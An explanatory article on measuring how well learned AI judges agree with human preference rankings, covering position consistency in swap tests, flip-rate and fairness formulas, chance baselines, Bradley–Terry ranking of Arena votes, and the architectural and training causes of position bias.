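# Position consistency and Kendall's tau as measures of how well learned judges agree with human preference rankings

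## What is a learned judge, and what human ranking is it compared with?

A learned judge is a model that predicts which of two or more responses people would prefer. The responses usually come from language models answering the same prompt. The judge may be a general-purpose language model prompted with grading instructions, or a model trained on records of human preferences. Researchers often use two measures to decide whether to trust a judge. Position consistency is the share of response pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict about the responses in both display orders. Kendall's tau measures how closely a ranking built from the judge's verdicts matches a human ranking, from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order).

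People use machine judges mostly to save money. A program can't check a travel blog post against an answer key, and older metrics, which count the words a response shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended questions. People can judge such responses, but this is slow and expensive. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 labellers, most of them graduate students, on answers that six models gave to 80 questions. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller 85% of the time, while two human labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time. The 85% figure also excludes every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. When ties were included and those pairs were counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with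 each other 63% of the time. Random verdicts would agree 33% of the time.

Many of these verdicts are used in leaderboards. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, study automatic leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, where many systems answer a fixed set of prompts and a strong model compares their responses. Judges also choose answers in best-of-n selection, where a model writes several responses to one prompt and the judge keeps the one it rates highest. They also supply rewards in training, where a model learns to produce responses that the judge scores well. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that feedback from AI models makes training much cheaper than human annotation does but suffers from position bias, a tendency to favour the response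 in a particular position regardless of its content.

### Scoring alone, in pairs or in lists

A reward model takes a prompt and a single response and returns a number. It is trained on pairs of responses to score the winner above the loser, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains. To compare two responses, the model scores each independently and the higher score wins, which is how *JudgeBench* (2024) distinguishes reward models from pairwise judges. Display order cannot affect the result because the model never sees the two responses together.

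A prompted language model can also score each response separately. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) asked ten language models for a mark from 0 to 100, for one of five labels running from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", or for a yes or no on whether a response was good, using the probability of "yes" as the score. Display order cannot affect separate scores, but this is no sign of good judgement, because it would also be true of a program that counted words. Coarse marks also produce ties. When Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, turned a judge's separate scores into comparisons, 67% of the pairs were tied.

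A pairwise judge receives two responses in one prompt and picks one or calls a tie. Seeing both together can reveal small differences that separate scores miss, but it can also introduce position bias, since one response has to come first. The design also requires many comparisons. Comparing every pair of n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings per prompt, and Gao and colleagues double that number by running each pairing in both orders. Doing the same for the 63 systems and 500 prompts in *JuStRank*, by Gera and colleagues, would take almost two million verdicts per judge. In their comparative tests, Gera and colleagues instead compared every system with one fixed opponent, an early version of GPT-4, which reduced the number to about 32,000.

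A listwise judge receives a set of responses at once and ranks them or picks the best. In one test in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the judge picks the best of four responses. Four responses can be displayed in 24 orders, compared with two for a pair, so checking every order for position effects quickly becomes impractical as the set grows. Gao and colleagues describe the listwise design as uncommon in benchmarks.

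All three designs can yield a ranking of the responses to a prompt. Scores only need to be sorted. Pairwise verdicts need some form of voting or tournament, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) notes, and unlike sorted scores, they can contain a cycle (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X).

### How human votes become a ranking

Human preference data, too, often consists of votes on single pairs of responses. An annotator can instead rank several responses to the same prompt, which gives more comparisons at once. Ranking four responses, for example, gives six pairwise preferences, which cannot form a cycle. To rank whole systems, someone must combine many judgements of either kind.

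Gera and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both take their human ranking of systems from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and, according to Angelopoulos in *$100M in eight months*, more than 82 million by June 2026.

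Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons because they thought so many strangers were unlikely to apply the same scoring scale. Later evidence supports that choice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Voters became harder to please but kept preferring the same model, so a ranking based on comparisons should stay accurate longer than one based on absolute scores.

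In an invented example of how votes turn into a ranking, visitors compare three systems, X, Y and Z. Under the equal schedule they compare each pair 70 times, while under the unequal one they compare some pairs far more often than others.

| | Equal schedule | Unequal schedule |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 42–28 | 60–40 |
| X against Z | 60–10 | 12–2 |
| Y against Z | 56–14 | 160–40 |
| Win rates of X, Y, Z | 73%, 60%, 17% | 63%, 67%, 20% |
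| Bradley–Terry strengths of X, Y, Z | 6, 4, 1 | 6, 4, 1 |

The win rate is a system's wins divided by its battles. On the equal schedule it gives the order X, Y, Z. On the unequal schedule Y overtakes X, although X won 60 of their 100 battles and also did better than Y against Z. Y's win rate is high because two thirds of its battles were against Z, the weakest system.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for the opposition. It gives each system a strength and makes the chance that one beats another depend on the difference:

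P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_Y − ξ_X))

Here ξ is the strength on a logarithmic scale. Writing s for e^ξ turns the right-hand side into s_X / (s_X + s_Y), and the table gives strengths as s. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In the example, strengths of 6, 4 and 1 for X, Y and Z fit both schedules exactly, so X ranks first under both. With these strengths, X should beat Y in 6/10 of their battles and Z in 6/7, and Y should beat Z in 4/5. Only the ratios matter, so 12, 8 and 2 would fit equally well.

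Arena deliberately pairs closely matched models more often, because separating them takes more votes, so models face unequal schedules. Chiang and colleagues reweight the votes to correct for this. The choice of ranking method matters less when every system meets every other on the same prompts. In that setting, Gao and colleagues found that win rates and the Bradley–Terry model mostly gave the same ranking. The company behind Arena, then called LMArena, has published the Bradley–Terry code for its leaderboards. To allow for uncertainty, Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie wholly above its own, so several models can share a rank.

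The leaderboard no longer relies only on human votes, however. In July 2026 Arena described AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of visitors' votes that now generates votes on newly released models. It scores two responses separately and converts the difference between their scores into a probability that one wins, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. A new model gets a provisional score in under an hour, with an "AutoEval" label that stays until enough human votes arrive. Anyone using the site as a source of human rankings therefore has to exclude entries with that label, or the test will partly compare one learned judge with another.

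### One verdict, one prompt, many systems

The smallest unit for comparing a judge with people is a single verdict. Verdict-level agreement is how often the judge's choice on a pair matches the human choice. Some matches happen by chance, so many papers report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. If two raters agree on 60% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.2.

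Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges read 4,000 Arena battles that already had a human vote, and the median kappa between judge and human was 0.22. That is low, but each battle's human vote came from a single visitor, and some disagreements may reflect that visitor's unusual taste.

Best-of-n selection depends instead on how well a judge orders several responses to the same prompt. A judge can agree with the reference labels across a whole dataset and still do this badly, because some prompts draw good responses from every model and others draw poor ones, and the judge can track that difference without knowing which response to a given prompt is best. On 5,000 Arena prompts with four responses each, Landesberg found a correlation of 0.47 between a judge's scores and the reference labels across the whole dataset, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing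 the response with the highest judge score captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick.

A system-level ranking combines many verdicts, so it depends on how a judge's errors are distributed as well as how many there are. In the equal schedule above, a judge that reverses 30% of the human verdicts at random lowers X's expected share against Y from 60% to 54% and shrinks the other margins too, but with enough votes the order is still X, Y, Z. A second judge agrees with people on 200 of the 210 battles (95%) but gives Y ten battles that people awarded to X. Y then finishes with 94 wins and X with 92, so the second judge reverses the top two and produces a worse ranking than the first, even though it agrees with people more often.

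Gera and colleagues argue that a judge that favours one system will misplace it in the ranking, even if the judge makes few mistakes overall. Real judges have such biases. Arena reported in autumn 2026 that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. But scattered errors can do little harm to a ranking. In Han and Kim's data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 0.30 with the human votes, yet its ranking of nine systems had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking.

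Position consistency needs no human labels. A researcher runs the judge twice on each pair of responses, once in each order, and counts the matching verdicts. This makes the measure easy to compute on any set of responses, including ones that no person has read. Because it uses no human labels, it cannot show whether people would agree with the judge's consistent choices.

Kendall's tau compares a judge's ranking with a human ranking of the same items, so its value depends on how researchers obtained the human ranking. Gera and colleagues had judges score responses to 500 set prompts, then compared the result with a ranking from Arena votes on other prompts of a similar kind. A low tau may therefore partly reflect the change of prompts. Han and Kim avoided this problem by using human votes on the same battles that their judges read.

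## How is position consistency computed when two responses are swapped?

The swap test runs a pairwise judge twice on the same two responses. In the original run, response X comes first in the prompt and response Y second. The swapped run reverses their order and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If only content affects the verdict, a judge that prefers X picks the first response in the original run and the second in the swapped run.

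Zheng and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each opening question in their benchmark, MT-Bench, and asked judges to choose between them. The test is hard because even people sometimes can't tell such answers apart. For each judge, they reported the share of pairs with consistent verdicts, the shares biased toward the first and the second answer, and the share of outputs in the wrong format.

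A judge that may call a tie has three possible verdicts in each run, so a pair can end in nine ways:

| | Swapped run: first slot | Swapped run: second slot | Swapped run: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run: first slot | First-slot flip | X wins twice | Half flip to first slot |
| Original run: second slot | Y wins twice | Second-slot flip | Half flip to second slot |
| Original run: tie | Half flip to first slot | Half flip to second slot | Tie twice |

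A pair of responses, X and Y, is consistent if the judge gives the same verdict (X wins, Y wins or a tie) in both orders. If the judge picks whichever response comes first both times, X wins in one order and Y in the other, so the pair is inconsistent. Papers differ in how they treat pairs with a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

The swap test measures a preference for a slot together with anything the prompt attaches to that slot. Prompts often call the responses "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and these labels stay in place when the responses are swapped. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of these labels by renaming the assistants. Anthropic's Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of pairs with the usual names but only 11% with new ones, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

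### Formulas and a worked example

Suppose a judge that cannot declare ties compares 100 pairs of responses in both orders. It picks the same response both times on 70 pairs, the first slot both times on 24, and the second slot both times on 6. If n is the number of pairs, C the number of consistent pairs, F the number of first-slot flips and S the number of second-slot flips, then C + F + S = n.

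| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position consistency | C / n | 0.70 |
| Flip rate | (F + S) / n | 0.30 |
| First-slot share of flips | F / (F + S) | 0.80 |
| Preference fairness | (S − F) / n | −0.18 |
| P(first), the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot | 0.5 + (F − S) / 2n | 0.59 |
| Net slot preference | Distance of P(first) from 0.5 | 0.09 |

Position consistency and the flip rate don't show whether a judge favors the first or second response. They are also imprecise with only 100 pairs, where an estimate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%.

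The share of flips that favor the first slot shows the direction of the position bias. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, call this share "inconsistent-pair primacy", and a value of 0.5 means that flips split evenly between the slots. It does not measure how common flips are. A judge with four first-slot flips and one second-slot flip in 100 pairs also scores 0.80, although it is consistent on 95 of them.

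Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, introduced the preference fairness score partly to avoid penalising such a judge. The score starts from a raw value, which multiplies each count of flips by its share of all flips:

raw score = S × S / (F + S) − F × F / (F + S)

In the example, the raw score is 6 × 0.2 − 24 × 0.8 = −18. This score is then rescaled so that −1 means the judge always picks the first slot, +1 means it always picks the second, and 0 means an even split. Raw scores for 100 pairs can range from −100 to 100, so the example's rescaled score is −0.18.

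The raw score equals (S² − F²) / (F + S), which reduces to S − F, so the shares cancel. As long as every inconsistent pair counts as a flip in one direction or the other, preference fairness is the pairs biased toward the second answer minus those biased toward the first, both of which Zheng and colleagues had already tabulated in 2023.

### Why opposite flips cancel

Net slot preference, |P(first) − 0.5|, comes from counting single verdicts instead of pairs. There are 2n of them. A consistent pair contributes one verdict for the first slot and one for the second, because the winning response appears once in each. A first-slot flip contributes two verdicts for the first slot and a second-slot flip contributes none. The first slot therefore collects C + 2F verdicts, and since C = n − F − S, this equals n + F − S. Dividing by 2n gives

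P(first) = 0.5 + (F − S) / 2n

In the example, the judge picks the first slot in 70 + 48 = 118 of the 200 verdicts, or 59%. If the 30 flips had split 15 to 15 between the slots, P(first) would be 0.5 and the judge would look unbiased, even though swapping the order would still change which response it preferred on 30% of pairs.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests models on replications of seven political science studies. In two of the studies, one model had almost the same flip rate, 8.8% and 8.5%, but different net biases. In one study, the flips leaned toward the second-listed statement, with a net bias of 0.036 on the probability scale. In the other, they nearly cancelled out, leaving a net bias of 0.003 toward the first.

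The formula also limits net slot preference to half the flip rate, and the absolute value of preference fairness to the flip rate. A judge with a position consistency of 0.95 has a flip rate of 0.05, so its fairness score must be between −0.05 and 0.05. Shi and colleagues report that fairer judges tend to be more consistent, and part of that pattern follows from this limit.

Several papers measure the same lean with a different sign or scale. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compares a candidate response with a fixed response in both orders. The judge's average lean toward the first slot is q + b when the candidate is in that slot and −q + b after the swap, where q is the preference for the candidate and b is the preference for that slot. Half the sum of the two averages is b, and half their difference is q.

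Suppose the candidate in the example wins 50 of the 70 consistent pairs, and each verdict counts as +1 if the first slot wins and −1 if the second slot wins. With the candidate first, the first slot wins 74 to 26, an average of 0.48. After the swap, it loses 44 to 56, an average of −0.12. The slot preference b is therefore 0.18, and q is 0.30. Because b is the fairness score with its sign reversed, it helps to check the sign convention before comparing papers.

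In another paper called *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik shows the judge two identical responses, so any preference must be positional. One run is enough because swapping identical texts leaves the prompt unchanged. This method measures bias only when the responses don't differ in content, so it may overstate the effect on ordinary pairs.

### What a random judge would score

Suppose a judge ignores the responses altogether. In each run it picks the first slot with probability a, the second with probability b and a tie with probability t. X wins twice if the judge picks the first slot in the original run and the second in the swapped one, which has probability ab. Y wins twice if the picks come in the opposite order, again with probability ab. Two ties have probability t². So

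chance consistency = 2ab + t²

Without ties, a random judge's expected consistency is at most 0.5, when it picks each slot equally often. If it picks the first slot 80% of the time, its expected consistency falls to 0.32. If it is equally likely to choose the first slot, the second slot or a tie, its expected consistency is 2/9 + 1/9, or one third.

A random judge with no slot preference has a position consistency of at least one third, and frequent ties raise it above that minimum. A judge that calls a tie 80% of the time and otherwise picks each slot equally often, without reading the responses, would score 0.66. A position consistency of 0.6 would therefore be better than chance for a judge that never calls ties but worse than chance for one that calls them 80% of the time.

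Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, warns against comparing position consistency with 0.5 for this reason and reports only the plain share of matching verdicts. That share describes each judge accurately, but to rank judges that call ties at different rates, a reader also needs to know how often each judge chose the first response, the second response or a tie.

### Noise or bias?

Flips can also come from randomness. A language model usually samples its output, so it may change its verdict even on an identical prompt. Repeat stability measures this by running the same prompt more than once, with the responses in the same order.

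A judge that always picks the first slot has perfect repeat stability, because it gives the same verdict on every rerun of the prompt. But its position consistency is zero, because it flips to the other response whenever the two are swapped. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a milder case in *Reliability without Validity*. Of the 17 judges they ran repeatedly on MT-Bench, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeat stability and the highest flip rate.

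Comparing swapped runs with identical reruns shows how much of the flip rate is noise. If order made no difference, swapping the responses would change the winner about as often as repeating the same request. In *JEV versus LLMs*, 493 repeated requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, so noise alone would flip about 1.4% of pairs, well below the observed flip rates of 8.8% and 8.5%.

Repeat stability also has a chance level. Shi and colleagues measure it as the share of runs that give the most common verdict on each prompt, averaged over prompts. With three runs, as they used, and two options, a judge choosing at random would give the same verdict every time in a quarter of cases and split two to one in the rest, for an average of 0.75. The values above 0.85 that they report for most capable judges are therefore less impressive than they look. Norman and colleagues use Krippendorff's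 alpha, which corrects for chance, so their figures are on a different scale.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a very high flip rate rules out pure noise even without repeats. Suppose a judge ignores position and picks its preferred response with probability p in each run. It flips if it picks that response in exactly one of the two runs, which has probability 2p(1 − p), or at most 0.5. A judge that ignores content and picks the first slot with probability q flips with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 0.5. Google's Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs in the paper's data, so noise alone cannot explain its flip rate. A judge that ignored content would need a q of about 0.88 to match it.

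A flip rate below 50% could come from noise or from a preference for one slot, but the direction of the flips can help distinguish them. Noise alone produces first-slot and second-slot flips equally often, each with probability p(1 − p). In the worked example, 24 of the 30 flips favor the first slot and 6 favor the second. Noise alone would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about once in 700 tries, so the judge almost certainly leans toward the first slot.

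An even split proves much less, because a judge may favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, found this within single datasets. They ran each order 12 times, and on at least 93% of pairs in every dataset, one of the two orders gave the same verdict in all 12 runs. They suggest that the verdict is steady when the better-liked response is in the favoured slot, and can waver after the swap because content and position then favour different responses. If so, repeating only one order may capture just the steady verdicts and understate the noise, so a careful test repeats both.

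Running each order more than once also changes the definition of consistency. Vardasbi and colleagues call a pair consistent only if every verdict in both orders names the same response. Under this rule, a judge with no position bias that picks response X 95% of the time would be consistent about 90% of the time with one run per order, but only 29% of the time with 12, because all 24 verdicts have to agree.

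Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses "flip rate" for the share of 50 trials in which the verdict differs from the most common one. The display order was random across those trials, so the figure mixes noise with position effects and is not comparable with a flip rate from a swap test.

### Choices that change the number

The tester first decides whether the judge may call a tie. Banning ties forces the judge to choose between responses it might have called equal, and changes the level of consistency expected by chance. Shi and colleagues allowed ties on only one of their two benchmarks, but their main text and appendix differ on which one. This makes it hard to compare a judge's consistency across the two benchmarks.

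If ties are allowed, we need a rule for half flips, where the judge declares a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as inconsistent whenever the swapped verdict is not the exact reverse of the original, so half flips are inconsistent. Suppose a judge has 62 consistent pairs, 18 full flips and 20 half flips. Its position consistency is 62% under that rule, 78% (62 of 80) if half flips are left out, and 82% if they count as consistent.

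The rule also affects measures of which slot a judge favors. *BayesJudge* (2026) separately counts pairs on which the judge picked the first slot twice, pairs on which it picked the second slot twice, and other mismatches. On a set of summaries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 biased pairs and picked the second slot twice on 68 of them. That is 48% of the biased pairs, but 64% if the 36 other mismatches are excluded.

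Ties can distort net slot preference even more. A judge that has no slot preference and calls ties 20% of the time picks the first slot in 40% of runs. If a tie counts as a non-win for the first slot, |P(first) − 0.5| is 0.1 for this unbiased judge. Norman and colleagues allowed ties on MT-Bench and report a value of 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with a flip rate of 0.189. Without ties, the value could not exceed half the flip rate, about 0.095, so ties or differences between the two sets of runs must account for the rest. Giving each slot half a point for a tie removes the distortion, and a half flip then moves P(first) half as far as a full flip.

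Shi and colleagues exclude unreadable answers from the total when computing position consistency, while Zheng and colleagues include them. If the judge in the worked example had also given unreadable answers on ten more pairs, its consistency would be 70% by the first method and 64% by the second. Under the second method, the flip rate no longer equals one minus position consistency, because the remainder also includes errors.

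A pair counts only if both verdicts are readable, so if 10% of outputs fail independently, 19% of pairs drop out. Shi and colleagues attribute errors to prompts that were too long for the judge and to answers in the wrong format, so the remaining pairs are probably not a random sample. In their tests on software design tasks, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had a position consistency of 0.92 but an error rate of 96%, and they flag the result as invalid. Reports of position consistency should therefore include the number of valid pairs.

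### From pairs to lists

With three or more responses, the number of possible orders grows too quickly to test them all, so testers usually rotate the list. Three responses appear as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, which puts each response in each position once. Shi and colleagues count a list as consistent if the judge picks the same winner in every rotation.

Position consistency is much harder to achieve with more than two responses. A judge that picks uniformly at random among k responses, without ties, chooses the same one in all k rotations with probability k × (1/k)^k, which is 50% for a pair, 11% for three responses and under 2% for four. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's consistency fell from 0.70 on pairs to 0.34 on lists of three. Much of such a drop would be expected even if the judge were no more biased, because three verdicts have to match instead of two.

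The direction of position bias is also harder to summarise with more than two responses. Shi and colleagues extend their fairness score by comparing the first position with all the others combined. With three responses, an unbiased random judge picks a later position two thirds of the time, so the score can suggest a preference for later positions where none exists.

Comparing each position's share of the picks with an equal share avoids this problem. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best image from a small pool. Over a full set of rotations for the pools of four, the four positions received 52.5%, 20.4%, 14.4% and 12.8% of the picks, against an equal share of 25%. The full set matters because with only three rotations of four images, each image misses one position, and a strong image can make the positions it appeared in look favoured.

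Position bias can carry over from pairwise comparisons to a whole list if a tournament shows each pair in only one order. *The Format is the Filter* describes a tournament in which the earlier-listed response always appeared first. Nvidia's Nemotron chose the first of four listed responses on 67.5% of prompts, and a DeepSeek model chose the last on 44.6%.

### Position-consistent accuracy

A judge can have 100% position consistency even if it always chooses the worse response. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses position-consistent accuracy, which counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders.

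Suppose the 100 pairs in the worked example have human labels, and the judge picks the better response on 56 of its 70 consistent pairs. Its position-consistent accuracy is 56%, because it is right in both orders on 56 of the 100 pairs. On each of the 30 flipped pairs, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so accuracy over all 200 verdicts is (112 + 30) / 200, or 71%. Accuracy on the consistent pairs alone is 56 / 70, or 80%. Without ties, position-consistent accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, averaged over both orders, minus half the flip rate.

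All three percentages describe the same judge, and papers may report any of them. The 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 leaves out flipped pairs, so it is most comparable to the 80% here.

Position-consistent accuracy has a lower chance level than ordinary accuracy. A judge picking at random, without ties or a slot preference, is right in both orders 25% of the time. A judge that always picks the first slot scores zero, although its accuracy averaged over both orders is 50%. Whitehouse and colleagues use position-consistent accuracy for JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, and accuracy in a single random order for RewardBench, another set of labelled pairs. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.3% on JudgeBench and 69.5% on RewardBench. The JudgeBench score is above chance even though it is below 50%, and the stricter scoring explains part of the gap between the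 two scores.

A low position-consistent accuracy can also result from either flips or consistent errors. In the worked example, the judge fails on 44 pairs, with 30 flips and 14 consistent choices of the worse response. Another judge could score the same 56% without any flips by consistently choosing the worse response in all 44 pairs. Reporting position consistency as well distinguishes the two judges.

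## Why do judges favour a position, and how often?

Pairwise judges are transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and updates a vector for each token layer by layer. Attention, the step that moves information between tokens, is the only step that treats a token differently depending on its position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace every effect of order to two parts of attention, the causal mask and the position encoding.

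### How order changes the computation

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If response X comes first, the judge encodes X without access to Y, then encodes Y with access to X. Swapping the responses reverses these roles, so the judge bases its verdict on different vectors even though the text of each response is the same.

The position encoding adds information about where each token is in the text. The most common version, rotary encoding, rotates a token's vectors by an angle that grows with its position, so the attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Attention tends to weaken with distance, which should favour the second response because it is closer to the verdict at the end of the prompt.

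The mask tends to favour early text instead. According to the mathematical analysis in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), this effect grows with the number of layers. The third token in a prompt, for example, draws on the first token both directly and through the second, which has already drawn on the first. Each layer adds more of these indirect paths. When a model combines the mask with an encoding that weakens attention with distance, the bias doesn't simply rise or fall along the prompt.

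Wang and colleagues looked for both effects by giving Meta's Llama 3 8B a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They compared normal runs with runs that blocked attention between documents. The comparison suggested that the mask generally helps documents near the start and rotary encoding helps those near the end.

The same intervention gave less consistent results on judges. On pairs of responses to reasoning problems, Llama 3 8B normally picked the better response 80% of the time when it came first and 66% when it came second, so it favoured the first position. With attention between the two responses blocked, the figures were 44% and 67%, so it favoured the second. But the same change made Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 7B favour the first position more strongly, with its accuracies going from 62% and 54% to 61% and 44%. The mask therefore affects both judges, but it doesn't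 push every judge toward the first response.

Wang and colleagues then removed both sources of order by letting the two responses attend to each other and setting their positions by a measure of importance that ignores display order. They prove that the altered model gives the same output in either order. Position bias can therefore enter the computation only through these two sources or through labels that stay with a slot rather than a response. The proof doesn't explain why an unaltered judge favours the first response or the second.

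Architecture alone can't explain why judges favour a position, because judges with the same two components favour opposite positions. The table gives the accuracy of six Qwen 1.5 models on RewardBench, a set of labelled response pairs.

| Model size (parameters) | Better response first | Better response second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 36.3% | 66.2% | −29.9 |
| 4 billion | 29.5% | 76.6% | −47.1 |
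| 7 billion | 61.4% | 59.6% | +1.8 |
| 32 billion | 74.2% | 74.8% | −0.6 |
| 72 billion | 79.6% | 69.5% | +10.1 |
| 110 billion | 87.2% | 75.7% | +11.5 |

A flip toward either slot is correct only when the better response is in that slot, so, ignoring ties, the last column is roughly the net percentage of pairs that flip toward the first slot. The two smallest models strongly favour the second response, and the two largest moderately favour the first. All six use a causal mask and rotary encoding, so the difference must come largely from what they learned in training.

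It is less clear what in the training causes this. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) studies models that sort search results, and proposes that uneven training data adds to the effect of architecture. If the relevant passages mostly appear in the same part of the training lists, a model can learn to favour that part. This is plausible for judges too, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis about search models.

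More direct evidence comes from switching off parts of trained judges. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, separate units that run in parallel. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited the internal activity of 41 judges while they ran. Switching off the heads that ranked highest for position bias reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. A small part of the network therefore accounts for much of the bias across tasks, but about half the bias remains and must come from elsewhere in the network.

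Mukherjee and Sitaram also give a reason to be wary of explanations untested by intervention. A common shortcut estimates a component's influence from its direct contribution to the output. Across the 41 judges, the shortcut's rankings of components correlated at only 0.31 with rankings based on what happened when each component was removed. The shortcut misses effects that pass through other components, and these indirect effects made up 82% of the biased effect.

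### A preference for a slot or for a label

Labels such as "A" stay with their slot in a swap test, so the test can't separate a preference for the slot from a preference for the label. Repeating the test with the labels reversed separates the two. Suppose that the first slot adds s to the log-odds of a response winning and the label A adds l. The swap test measures s + l when the first response is labelled A and the second B, and s − l when the labels are reversed. If the two measurements are 0.9 and −0.5, then s is half their sum, 0.2, and l is half their difference, 0.7, so this judge's bias is mostly towards the label.

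Zheng and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they ran the renaming test on Claude-v1 in 2023. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem, but the evidence on them conflicts. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) concludes that models' preferences for certain options come mainly from the labels, and that position has a less regular effect that depends on the model and task. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated one of the tests behind this conclusion, which shuffles the options together with their labels, and found it inconclusive because the results varied so much between models. It then replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no obvious order. The models' preferences still changed unpredictably, so neutral labels don't reliably isolate the effect of position.

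Labels and positions can matter even when a judge reads only one response. Separate scoring, discussed in the first section, removes the effect of response order because there is no second response to swap. But if the prompt lists the possible scores, the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and the order of the scores can affect its answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) moved each score through every position in the list and found statistically significant position bias across six judges and four datasets, and the pattern varied by model.

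Whether a judge reasons in writing before its verdict also affects its position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judgements of the same pair in both orders, with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference between the two judgements, even where it raised the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so written reasoning seems to have produced more cases of extreme bias. With lists of responses, however, the method with the least position bias had the judge write down pairwise preferences before ranking the list.

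### Early measurements

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of their pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most flips favoured the first response. The pairs were deliberately hard, so the same judges would flip less often on ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues report that another early paper, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, also linked flips to difficulty, finding that the two orders gave conflicting verdicts more often when the responses had similar scores.

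In *Judging the Judges*, Shi and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and over 150,000 judgements. They used the benchmarks MT-Bench (general questions) and DevBench (software design). Judges compared every response with a fixed alternative, which was an answer by the model Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human solution on DevBench. Each judge gave 4,800 verdicts on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench, half with the responses in each order.

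On MT-Bench, position consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On DevBench the range was wider, from 0.23 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for Llama 3.3 70B. These ranges leave out Gemini 1.5 Flash, which would have ranked first on DevBench with 0.92, because 96% of its outputs there were errors. Its score therefore rests on at most about 45 of the 1,120 pairs, which a reader could not tell from a table that gave consistency without the error rate. On MT-Bench, where it made no errors, the same model scored 0.67.

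A judge that was consistent on one benchmark wasn't always consistent on the other. Llama 4 Scout, one of seven further models in an appendix by Shi and colleagues, had a consistency of 0.79 on MT-Bench but 0.12 on DevBench. Its preference fairness on DevBench was 0.88, so when its choice changed with the order of the answers, it almost always favoured the second slot. Its repeat stability there was 0.98, so random variation between runs can't explain the low consistency.

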